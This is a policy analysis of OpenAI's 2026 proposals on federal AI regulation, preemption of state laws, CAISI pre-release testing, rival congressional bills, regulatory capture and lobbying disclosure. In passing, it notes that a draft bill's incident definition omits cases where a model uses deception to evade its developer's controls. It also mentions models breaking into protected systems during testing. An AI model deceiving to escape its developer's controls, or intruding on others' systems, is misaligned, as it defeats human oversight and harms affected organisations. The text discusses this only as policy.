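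Congress first tried to block state AI laws without setting a national standard to replace them. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. The Senate's Byrd rule keeps matters unrelated to the budget out of such bills, so the Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition for receiving federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. A state could still have regulated AI, but it would have lost that money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Later that year Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up because of opposition from both parties.

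The best argument for a single standard is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country. Building a separate one for Illinois would be impractical, so the strictest state's rules may in effect apply in all the others, whose voters had no say in them. The federal government also has resources that no state can match. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for federal legislation dated 2 June 2026, lists classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

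Companies have more self-interested reasons too. They would have one legislature to persuade instead of fifty, and they might get weaker rules from it.

States have passed frontier safety laws, but Congress has not. If Congress overrides those laws and then underfunds its own regulator, Americans could have fewer enforceable rules than before. Supporters of federal legislation share this concern. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but concluded that the bill's sweeping preemption of state laws would make it harmful on balance as written.

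Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that draft. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, found that the clause could preempt three state laws on frontier developers.

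The states would have lost some protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the California and New York laws and found that its definition of a critical safety incident was broader in one respect, because it did not require anyone to be harmed. But the definition left out cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, so developers would no longer have had to report those cases as critical incidents if the draft had displaced the state laws.

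The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general. OpenAI itself writes that the laws of California, New York and Illinois share common requirements. New York's safety rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so few companies have to comply, and those that do can afford lawyers. Preemption makes more sense as a precaution, since another state could still pass a very different law.

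### Reverse federalism and the state laws

OpenAI's current answer to the dispute is "reverse federalism". Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, explains in a September statement that states would pass similar safety laws, which together would become a national baseline in practice, and Congress would then turn that baseline into federal law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) adds that states should keep strengthening their standards until Congress acts.

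Preemption comes last in this sequence. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published on 3 June supports preemption "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", and only of state laws that address the same frontier safety risks. The blueprint leaves youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education to the states. This is a much narrower request than the 2025 moratorium, which would have stopped most state regulation of AI without replacing it with federal rules.

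The state laws OpenAI wants Congress to build on are milder than SB 1047. After the fight over that bill, legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish documents explaining how they assess and reduce risks and secure their models. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

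OpenAI now says it has supported all three. Its support for SB 53 was more qualified while the bill was before the legislature. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have let OpenAI meet the state's requirements largely through commitments it had already made. Its support for SB 315 is more convincing, because it named the bill in its June agenda a month before Illinois enacted it.

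OpenAI's position on another Illinois bill, SB 3444, is less clear. Press reports in spring 2026 said that OpenAI backed the bill, which would limit developers' liability. The June agenda does not mention it, and in the blueprint OpenAI says that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors from responsibility". If the reports are right, OpenAI either changed its position within weeks or still considers a narrower liability limit acceptable, which the word "blanket" would allow.

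The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which published a critical markup of the blueprint, considers liability the hardest part to define. OpenAI states it as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to write a workable standard. The institute argues that without such a standard, violating the other obligations would have no consequences.

### What OpenAI asked for in June

The June blueprint is far more specific than the April summary. OpenAI wants a federal law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure the files that contain their unreleased models. The most capable developers would also undergo regular technical assessments. These would cover progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

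OpenAI also proposes mandatory government testing before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, already tests some models under voluntary agreements. OpenAI would make it a permanent institution with more money and staff. Once CAISI was ready, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it. CAISI would assess each model's dangers and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

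However, the blueprint says CAISI's role should be "not to approve or block deployments", a retreat from the licensing that Altman advocated in 2023. Developers could also deploy without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment.

If five developers each released four new models a year, and CAISI had one team that needed a month for each evaluation, the team could finish only 12 of the 20. That exception could let the other eight go on sale without a completed test. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. It also questions OpenAI's plan to build up a market of private assessors, suggesting that government assessors could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier labs to cover.

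OpenAI has serious reasons for denying CAISI a veto. It wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to keep developers responsible for their own decisions. A company that released a model against published government advice would also face hard questions if the model later caused harm. But that prospect would deter companies much more if victims could sue, so the argument again depends on the liability rules that OpenAI leaves vague.

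The timing is also a problem. OpenAI wants federal law to preempt state laws once the framework is "in place", but it doesn't define that phrase, and it would introduce CAISI's new powers gradually. If "in place" means that Congress has passed the law, the state laws could lapse before the federal tests begin. If it means that CAISI is operating with its new powers, the states would keep their laws until then.

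### Which April ideas became requests

The June documents and Lehane's September statement show how far OpenAI had taken the ideas in its paper.

| April idea | Later request to lawmakers |
|---|---|
| Audits | A federal duty for large developers to hire an independent auditor every year |
| Incident reporting | A federal duty to report critical incidents |
| Tools against misuse | Public investment in cyber and biological defence, and a California bill on screening orders for synthetic genes |
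| Ways to verify AI output | A requirement for AI tools to mark the images, sound and video they generate |
| International coordination | Cooperation between national AI institutes, with no specific bill |
| Limits on government use of AI | A ban on federal agencies using untested frontier models |
| Containment playbooks | None yet, though OpenAI lists them as an idea for the future |
| Corporate governance and public input | No specific request |
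| Data centres that pay their own way | State rules that charge data centres for the extra costs they create |
| Right to AI | Support for training, access in schools and libraries, and adoption by small businesses |
| Wealth fund, tax reform, portable benefits and adaptive safety net | A commitment to work on them with policymakers |

The June agenda lists incident reporting twice, once as part of the state laws OpenAI supports and again among "more ambitious ideas" for later. The April version also covered near misses, while the federal reporting requirement in the blueprint applies to critical incidents involving models already in use. The request on government use has changed more. It is now for testing a model before an agency buys it, which protects the agency from a faulty product but does little to limit what the agency may do to citizens with a model that works.

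OpenAI went further on electricity than it had in April. Its agenda supports requiring state utility commissions to set special rates for large users, so that data centres pay the additional costs they cause. It also supports disclosure of data centres' water and electricity use, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets. This partly answers Nemitz's objection that the paper contained no call for disclosure.

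The large economic ideas made much less progress. OpenAI gives them half a sentence near the end of a passage on the workforce, where it says it is committed to an agenda that "contemplates portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets". It names no bill, sponsor or rate for any of them, though the same document cites three specific state safety laws and sets out the powers a federal agency should have.

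This difference exists partly because state legislators had already drafted the safety laws that OpenAI endorsed, while a national wealth fund would need a new federal statute and a source of money. Republicans also controlled Congress and were unlikely to raise taxes on capital. Still, OpenAI wrote a detailed blueprint for a federal safety regime that did not yet exist, and it could have done the same for the fund.

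In October OpenAI backed a bill for voluntary reporting of workforce data, in line with the agenda's support for "workforce transparency measures". Better data would help show when the adaptive safety net should start paying out. But employers replacing many of their staff with AI have little reason to volunteer the figures, so the data could miss the job losses that the payments should cover. The bill is a modest step towards one of the April ideas and does not commit anyone to funding it.

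### Mandatory rules and "speed limits"

OpenAI took a firmer position on safety in Lehane's September statement. He asked Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, and to apply them only to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He also wanted developers to notify any organisation whose protected systems a model had broken into during development or testing. This would fill a gap in the June blueprint, which covered only incidents involving models already in use.

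In the same statement he endorsed four California bills, on independent assessors, AI auditors, chatbots used by children and gene synthesis. All four had already passed the legislature, and OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. An endorsement at that stage is too late to help a bill through committee, but it can still influence the governor's decision. OpenAI's campaign against SB 1047 had also continued to that stage.

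Lehane attributes the change of mind to a recent jump in AI capabilities. Bullock says a remarkable political shift took place in Washington, including in the White House, in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. Either development could plausibly explain the change of mind, and the timing fits both.

Some of OpenAI's critics doubted that its requests in Congress were as strict as its public statements. Five days after Lehane's statement, Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Lehane had already argued for compromise, writing that Congress should not let the perfect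 become the enemy of the good. But a compromise would be worse for safety than no law if it produced a weak federal law that preempted the states.

On 1 November, two days before the midterms, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described what OpenAI planned to do after the vote. Lehane's team had been collecting proposals since August, some new and some repackaged. The main safety proposal was mandatory "speed limits" for the most powerful AI, accompanied by a more aggressive campaign in Congress. On the economy, OpenAI was still developing ideas to support workers through disruption and widen access to training. Lehane said the company wanted to "inform the moment via the power of ideas", and the columnists noted that it was aiming partly at future presidential candidates.

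In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which is somewhat different from a speed limit. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the leading laboratories to agree on such limits and to have safeguards ready before each step up. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures and human capabilities grew.

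This proposal would cap how far AI may surpass people at any given stage, rather than how fast it improves, as a speed limit would. Enforcing the cap would require measuring the gap between AI and people, but OpenAI admitted in June that policymakers had no reliable way to measure even progress towards recursive self-improvement. Making an agreement among laboratories mandatory would also require a law, which Lehane had promised to seek.

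Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd for the head of a leading AI company to call for someone to slow the technology down. OpenAI can slow its own work, and Lehane says it has done so before. But a company that slows alone may fall behind its rivals, which is a reasonable argument for limits that apply to every company.

On the same day, Amodei said Anthropic was unilaterally delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop later ones. He, too, called for a "speed limit" on the industry.

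### Other developers and the bills in Congress

Anthropic has been more cautious than OpenAI about preemption. Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025 and argued for a federal transparency standard instead. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. This was before the debate turned towards mandatory federal safety rules. Some of the industry's super PACs have also campaigned for preemption.

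Congress has since moved away from the industry's preferred version. In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of their earlier draft. It would have set national rules on audits, incident reports and catastrophic risk, and Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's preemption clause was narrower than the draft's. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favoured the bill, said the clause would have overridden new state laws on those subjects but generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

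By 4 December there were three main proposals, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, much as Altman recommended in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire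 external safety auditors.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. CAISI could require developers to set and observe limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop new models. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft is the only bipartisan proposal of the three, with one Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy.

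In its June blueprint, OpenAI opposed a federal power to block releases and wanted preemption once a federal framework was in place. All three proposals conflict with the blueprint on both points. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the "speed limits" OpenAI promised in November, but it has the strictest liability rules. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

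## How a company policy paper influences debate, and how this one was received

No official has to respond to OpenAI's April paper, and OpenAI can drop any of the paper's twenty ideas without explanation. Such a paper can still influence policy, mainly by changing which questions officials think they need to answer.

### Agenda-setting and regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with specialists to give the most detailed account of how AI companies influence American policy. It counts a policy as regulatory capture only if the policy harms the public interest and resulted from industry influence on policymakers. Successful lobbying for a good law is therefore not regulatory capture.

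This definition is broader than the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971. He described established firms that welcome strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep newcomers out. Wei's team also counts rules that are too weak or missing. OpenAI's paper mentions regulatory capture only in Stigler's sense. In a passage that Noema quotes, OpenAI says governments should regulate AI "not to entrench incumbents through regulatory capture" but to protect children and national security and to encourage innovation. Most of the specialists instead feared weak regulation or none, and only three discussed companies using AI rules against competitors.

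Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The interviewees were anonymous and included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four of the interviews were with European experts. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

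| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, briefings and other direct lobbying |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing research, for example through funding or access to computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing it selectively |
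| Status | 7 | Using technical reputation or social prestige to persuade |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing news coverage, for example through sponsored content |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Political money, speaking invitations and other favours |

These counts show in how many interviews experts identified a channel as important, not how much any channel changed a law. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted answers that people would not have thought of. The study also excluded influence that benefits the public. Its figure for donations is probably out of date, because the industry's largest election funds did not exist when the study was done.

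Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy, and the researchers warn against concluding that they had. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are less cautious in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, calling the companies' control of narrative and regulation a significant threat to the rule of law.

Agenda-setting can also keep a subject out of the debate. Wei's team cites "Two Faces of Power", a 1962 article in which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that a group also exercises power when it confines public decisions to issues that do not threaten it. One interviewee said, for example, that an outsized focus on using AI to generate text and images lets police and military uses go ignored.

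Other companies do this too. The interviewees' examples included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, safety rules the company wrote for itself in 2023. One expert said such announcements essentially set the agenda for regulation. The researchers add that self-regulation can often be beneficial, so agenda-setting is not necessarily harmful.

### How the paper could influence policy

OpenAI assumes that superintelligence is coming, which leaves governments to work out how to adapt. None of the paper's twenty ideas would limit how far or how fast AI advances, a subject OpenAI took up in the autumn. Nemitz lists other omissions, including antitrust enforcement, data privacy and AI companies' growing power. A legislator using the paper as a checklist would find nothing about whether an AI company had grown too large.

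The paper also gives options to officials who have little time or expertise to develop their own. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from experts, and that the dominant technology companies providing this help have a stake in the outcome. One of the experts Wei interviewed thought the period before anyone drafts a bill might be the most important, because it determines what the draft looks like.

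When lawmakers borrow a proposal from a policy paper, they start with its details too. The think tank Searchlight, in *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*, welcomed OpenAI's idea of an adaptive safety net but objected to one feature, temporary help for workers in particular industries that AI disrupts. It compared this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct federal programme with restrictive eligibility rules, and wanted help for all unemployed workers, including those who could not prove that they had lost their jobs because of AI. If Congress began with OpenAI's version, supporters of broader benefits would first have to argue for removing that restriction.

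OpenAI's paper also says policymakers and AI companies should "work together" on how to finance the public wealth fund, so the companies that might have to pay would help decide how much. Lucia Velasco, the development bank economist who took the paper seriously as an attempt to set the agenda, told Goldman that the conversation should not end with the company that started it.

In *Debatable*, Chalfant (2026) asked three people in Washington how much influence the industry should have. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, said AI companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought the larger problem was that governments often do not know what questions to ask. Nathan Leamer, whose group is affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future,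 said regulating AI without working closely with its builders was a "dangerous fantasy".

Hauser and Leamer disagree less than these remarks suggest. Hauser wants the government to collect as much information from companies as it can, and Leamer says academics, government and voters should also have a role. Their remaining dispute is over who writes the rules, which is a separate question because a company can explain how its models work without helping to set its own taxes.

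Many of the twenty ideas would also shift attention from what OpenAI must do to what governments should do. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI could create formal ways for the public to influence its models "tomorrow". He also says that OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under control, but gave it 1–2% on ageing hardware and later dissolved it. He suspects that OpenAI now wants taxpayers to fund such work. But a company's own safety team cannot replace public oversight, and OpenAI's critics generally want governments to do more of it. His account supports checking OpenAI's promises more than it supports rejecting its call for public institutions.

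Sincere warnings can also lead to regulatory capture. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes this with a theory named after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle and the bootleggers who profited from them. In the theory, "Baptists" persuade lawmakers to see an unfamiliar technology mainly as a source of harm, and industry lobbyists, the "bootleggers", then bend the resulting rules towards their own interests. OpenAI could play both parts, since it employs researchers who worry about superintelligence and a global affairs team that represents the company's interests.

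### The launch

OpenAI gave Axios the story first. Allen and VandeHei led their newsletter on the morning of 6 April with Altman's half-hour interview. OpenAI scheduled its online event for 2 p.m. Washington time, and Goldman's Fortune article appeared at 5:27 p.m.

An exclusive lets a company choose who describes its work first. The Axios columnists were sceptical and called the paper "a play to shape regulation before regulation shapes them". But they also described it as a "detailed blueprint" and wrote that AI companies would provide part of the wealth fund's initial money. Their readers could reasonably have thought that OpenAI had offered to pay, which it had not.

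The comparison with the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's reforms during the Great Depression, also spread quickly. In the paper, OpenAI credits the New Deal and the earlier Progressive Era with modernising the social contract, and Altman told Axios that America needed reform on that scale again. Even hostile writers adopted the phrase. The New Republic's *Sam Altman Is Giving OpenAI a Makeover to Woo Democrats* opened with it. According to Axios, Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team, had earlier pitched a "new deal" for cryptocurrency.

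OpenAI called its ideas a "starting point for discussion". That phrase let it treat every objection as a contribution, and nobody could later accuse it of breaking a promise. The phrase also suits a subject with no settled answers. If OpenAI had sent Congress a finished tax bill, critics could have accused it of trying to write the law.

The New Yorker published Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation of Altman on the same day. The article, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", is 16,000 words long, according to the podcast episode *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Altman had given the reporters many interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), so OpenAI knew that an article was coming.

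Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI knew when the investigation would be published or chose its launch date in response. If OpenAI hoped to distract attention from the investigation, it had little success, since Goldman, Salvaggio and The New Republic all mentioned it in their coverage of the paper. The timing gave them another reason to ask whether readers should trust Altman's promises.

Seventeen days earlier, on 20 March, the White House had published its own recommendations for national AI legislation. OpenAI's paper came out when members of Congress were already considering what a federal law should contain. The timing helped OpenAI get attention, but the paper was not necessarily a response to the White House. If the drafting took months, as Ecoffet recalled, it probably began before the recommendations appeared.

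The New Republic's theory that OpenAI was preparing for a Democratic victory in the midterms is also a guess, based on the paper's progressive vocabulary and policies. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI would promote the ideas in the states, where they had a better chance in an election year, and that politicians "follow where the voters are". Persuading the public first and legislators afterwards would be useful whichever party won.

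### Those who welcomed it

Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, blamed politicians for leaving a company to propose industrial policy. He thought Congress was too deferential to the president and the Democrats had run out of ideas. He was most enthusiastic about the wealth fund, because the richest tenth of Americans own 93% of shares and would otherwise receive most of the gains from AI. But the paper lacks a mechanism for funding it, so he borrowed Altman's earlier proposal for a levy on large companies. His argument therefore supports a wealth fund in general more than it supports OpenAI's version.

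Feliz, the former Senate adviser, had heard the ideas before and thought the paper lacked a mechanism for carrying them out. But she told Goldman that OpenAI was right that American institutions and safety nets were falling behind, and that the conversation needed to happen "at this level at this moment". A prominent company can be useful by bringing renewed attention to old ideas.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, called the paper a real improvement on OpenAI's earlier, vaguer documents. He liked the proposals for audits, incident reports and limits on some government uses of AI. His praise is notable because he had accused OpenAI of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, including Encode.

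Searchlight was more tactical. It saw OpenAI's obvious financial interest as a reason for caution but thought lawmakers should hold the company to its stated values. It also noted that OpenAI was now on record supporting something like Searchlight's own plan for a national fund to modernise the electricity grid, and advised Congress to remember this. A non-binding paper can therefore constrain its author a little, because opponents could quote it if OpenAI later opposed a similar fund.

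### The objections

*No "New Deal" for OpenAI* makes the fullest case that the company committed itself to nothing. It notes that OpenAI says policymakers "could" raise taxes on capital, which leaves the decision to others at a later date. It then lists concessions the company could have made immediately, such as restoring the limit on investors' returns that it removed in its restructuring.

OpenAI can fairly reply that a company that voluntarily paid a levy that its rivals did not would weaken itself and barely change the country's tax base. But this does not explain why OpenAI made no modest commitment on electricity or the wealth fund.

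Leicht's charge of "regulatory nihilism" implies that a company can look responsible by proposing unlikely reforms while the rules it faces stay the same. Axios similarly wrote that AI companies in general can propose sweeping ideas that are unlikely to be adopted "and still claim they warned Washington". However, OpenAI's paper also proposes audits and incident reporting, which Congress could require without remaking the economy, and OpenAI later supported laws that require them. Leicht's criticism has proved much more accurate about the wealth fund and the taxes than about the safety proposals.

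Salvaggio coined the word "policymercial" for what he saw as an advertisement presented as policy. He argued that OpenAI was selling "the distant future" and diverting attention from present problems, such as lawsuits by authors and journalists and the time people spend checking text and code that AI produces. The cybersecurity threats, however, were closer than he thought. Altman had told Axios that he expected significant ones within a year, and within days of the interview, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model widely because it was too good at finding serious software vulnerabilities. Salvaggio's point about present problems still stands, because a country can prepare for superintelligence and also settle who owes authors money for training data, and OpenAI's paper addresses only the first.

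Nemitz, a former director at the European Commission, contrasts the paper's language about democracy and broad participation with OpenAI's lobbying against binding rules. He argues that the company talks about accountability to protect its reputation while resisting oversight. His argument is persuasive on SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. His evidence on data centre secrecy is weaker because it concerns Microsoft and a trade association rather than OpenAI.

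Nemitz also suspects that OpenAI wants audits because only large companies could afford them. But OpenAI would apply the strictest rules to the most capable models, including its own, and leave smaller developers mostly alone. One of Wei's interviewees thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when a single training run could cost billions of dollars. OpenAI's interests are also fairly easy to see. It names itself among the firms that might end up with too much of the wealth, and almost every reviewer noticed what it stood to gain.

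Nemitz and *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* also both object that American workers won the original New Deal after decades of strikes, many of them violent, and that industry did not offer it to them. The essay mentions that Frances Perkins, later Roosevelt's labour secretary, saw workers jump from the windows of the Triangle Shirtwaist factory during the fire that killed 146 people in 1911. OpenAI describes the institutions that followed, such as labour protections and social insurance, but leaves out the unions and voters who forced employers to accept them.

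Some executives helped design the New Deal. The council that advised Roosevelt's officials on Social Security in 1934 included leaders from General Electric, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Eastman Kodak. So a company's involvement does not prove that a reform is a sham. But those executives were advising a government that already intended to act and had the votes. OpenAI's economic proposals had no comparable support in Congress in 2026, and the paper does not suggest how to build that support.

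Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute objects to the New Deal itself, which he believes left behind bureaucracy and distorted markets. He argues that subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships tie government to a few dominant firms, while start-ups struggle with paperwork. He would forbid federal subsidies for AI and rely more on insurance, contracts and competition to control risk. He also doubts that benefits meant to be temporary ever end.

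Crews's warning about dominant firms is plausible, and Nemitz, who wants far more regulation, shares it. Both object to companies and governments designing policy together. But insurance and contracts work best when a company can pay for the damage it causes, and an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Crews is also too pessimistic about temporary benefits, since extended unemployment benefits have repeatedly started and stopped in individual states. He does agree with OpenAI about preempting excessive state regulation and making sure that data centres have enough power.

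### Signs of a sincere proposal

A sincere company would want its ideas to become law even if they cost it money, while a purely strategic one would want credit for proposing them and would be content if nothing happened. Either could have published OpenAI's paper, so its publication is weak evidence of which kind OpenAI is.

Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and that 90% of sincere companies and 80% of strategic ones would publish such a paper. The paper should raise the reader's estimate that the company is sincere from 50% to only 53%. Suppose instead that 40% of sincere companies but only 5% of strategic ones would irrevocably give shares to a public fund. Such a gift should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. If the company made no gift, the estimate should fall to 39%, a smaller change, because most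 sincere companies would not make one either.

A company shows its commitment to its proposals most clearly by giving money it cannot take back. Altman later suggested that the government could receive 5% of OpenAI, which would be strong evidence of commitment if the company made it a binding offer.

A company's support for a bill is more significant when the bill would require the company to do something new. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs and their competitors have to catch up. By that standard, OpenAI's support for annual independent audits is more significant than its support for publishing safety documents that it already produces.

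The same test applies to Anthropic, whose proposals in April centred on transparency, government evaluation of AI systems and stricter export controls, according to Axios. Transparency rules add little burden for a company that already publishes most of the information, and export controls mainly hurt chipmakers and foreign competitors. Anthropic took a more obvious risk when it resisted the Pentagon over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, because it could lose government business. Its resistance is better evidence of sincerity about those uses of AI than about its wider policy agenda.

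OpenAI has accepted one cost in writing. In its June agenda, it went beyond recommending that data centres pay their own way and wrote, "We commit to paying our own way on energy". Outsiders could check this against utility contracts and electricity rates, although the exceptions OpenAI wants for commercial secrets might make that harder. The agenda also partly meets Nemitz's test, which was that OpenAI should support binding safety laws, mandatory disclosure of data centres' energy and water use, and reforms that give workers real power. It supports safety laws and disclosure, but not new bargaining rights for workers.

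A company's private conduct is harder to observe, but Wei's team reports that many AI companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Calvin pointed Goldman to the public campaign by Leading the Future against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. The group's biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Calvin hoped the paper meant an end to attacks on politicians for promoting the policies that OpenAI now endorsed.

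## Lobbying officials in Washington, the US states and Europe

OpenAI publishes its policy papers, but it mostly meets officials in private. US law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, but not which side they take. A filing that mentions AI safety legislation could therefore come from a company opposing a bill or one supporting it.

### What lobbyists do

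In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that lobbyists' behavior doesn't fit the common view that they buy legislators' votes or change their minds. Lobbyists mostly visit legislators who already agree with them and seldom approach opponents or the undecided, a poor strategy for winning votes. The evidence for vote-buying also implies implausibly low prices. In one careful study that Hall and Deardorff discuss, farm groups appeared to win votes on the 1985 farm bill with an extra $180 in contributions. Legislators also regularly seek advice from think tanks and charities that have no campaign money to offer.

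Hall and Deardorff propose that lobbying works as a subsidy. A legislator who wants to influence a law has to draft proposals, find allies and negotiate, and no legislator has enough staff to do this for every issue they care about. Lobbyists give research, political intelligence and labour to legislators who share their goals, which helps those legislators get more done without changing their opinions.

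Suppose a senator's staff have 100 hours a month for two bills, one on AI audits and one on housing, and spend 50 on each. An AI company that supports audits offers 40 hours of research and drafting. The senator can now put 90 hours into the audit bill, or move 20 of her staff's hours from it to housing and give each bill 70. The audit bill advances faster in both cases, even though her views haven't changed.

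AI legislation suits this kind of lobbying because few congressional offices could study every bill. Members of Congress introduced at least 99 bills related to AI between the start of 2025 and October 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the government watchdog POGO. OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law is the kind of help that Hall and Deardorff describe.

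The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig draws a darker conclusion from the theory. Matt Yglesias summarises his argument in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Some causes attract more help than others, so if nobody offers the senator 40 hours of work on housing, she will tend to spend more time on the parts of her agenda that rich organisations share. Money has then changed what Congress works on, even though she takes no bribe. OpenAI's June documents would likewise help her far more with audits than with a public wealth fund.

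Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' minds, but think the conditions for this are fairly uncommon. Those conditions may hold for AI, because the subject is new and many legislators have no settled view of it. Economists also still draw on the older explanations. In their review of the evidence, *Empirical Models of Lobbying*, Bombardini and Trebbi (2019) emphasise both the trading of favours and the supply of information.

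If lobbying mainly subsidizes the work of allied legislators, it will rarely change their votes. It will affect how well their bills are written and how hard they work on them, which outsiders can seldom measure.

### What American companies disclose

US federal law defines lobbyists narrowly. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, a lobbyist is someone whom a client pays for services that include more than one lobbying contact, and who spends at least 20% of her time for that client on lobbying over three months. An employee who works 500 hours for an AI company in a quarter and spends 90 of them lobbying would not count, because that is only 18% of her time. A chief executive who visits Washington for a few days would normally fall below the threshold too. Altman held meetings on Capitol Hill on 3 June, the day OpenAI published its policy agenda.

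Firms that only advise a client also do not appear in the filings. The AI defence company TurbineOne works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on its messaging, but Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for it and does not disclose the fees, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. GAO audits a sample of filings each year, but the law does not require it to check whether they cover all the lobbying that took place.

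In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $1.56 million on federal lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI reported $1.02 million, nearly double, according to Fortune (2026). Both were company records. Meta spent $7.1 million, about $900,000 less than in the same quarter of 2025.

Comparisons of lobbying spending depend on what the filings include. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Google spent $2.9 million in that quarter, while Fortune reports $4.13 million for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which files through several subsidiaries.

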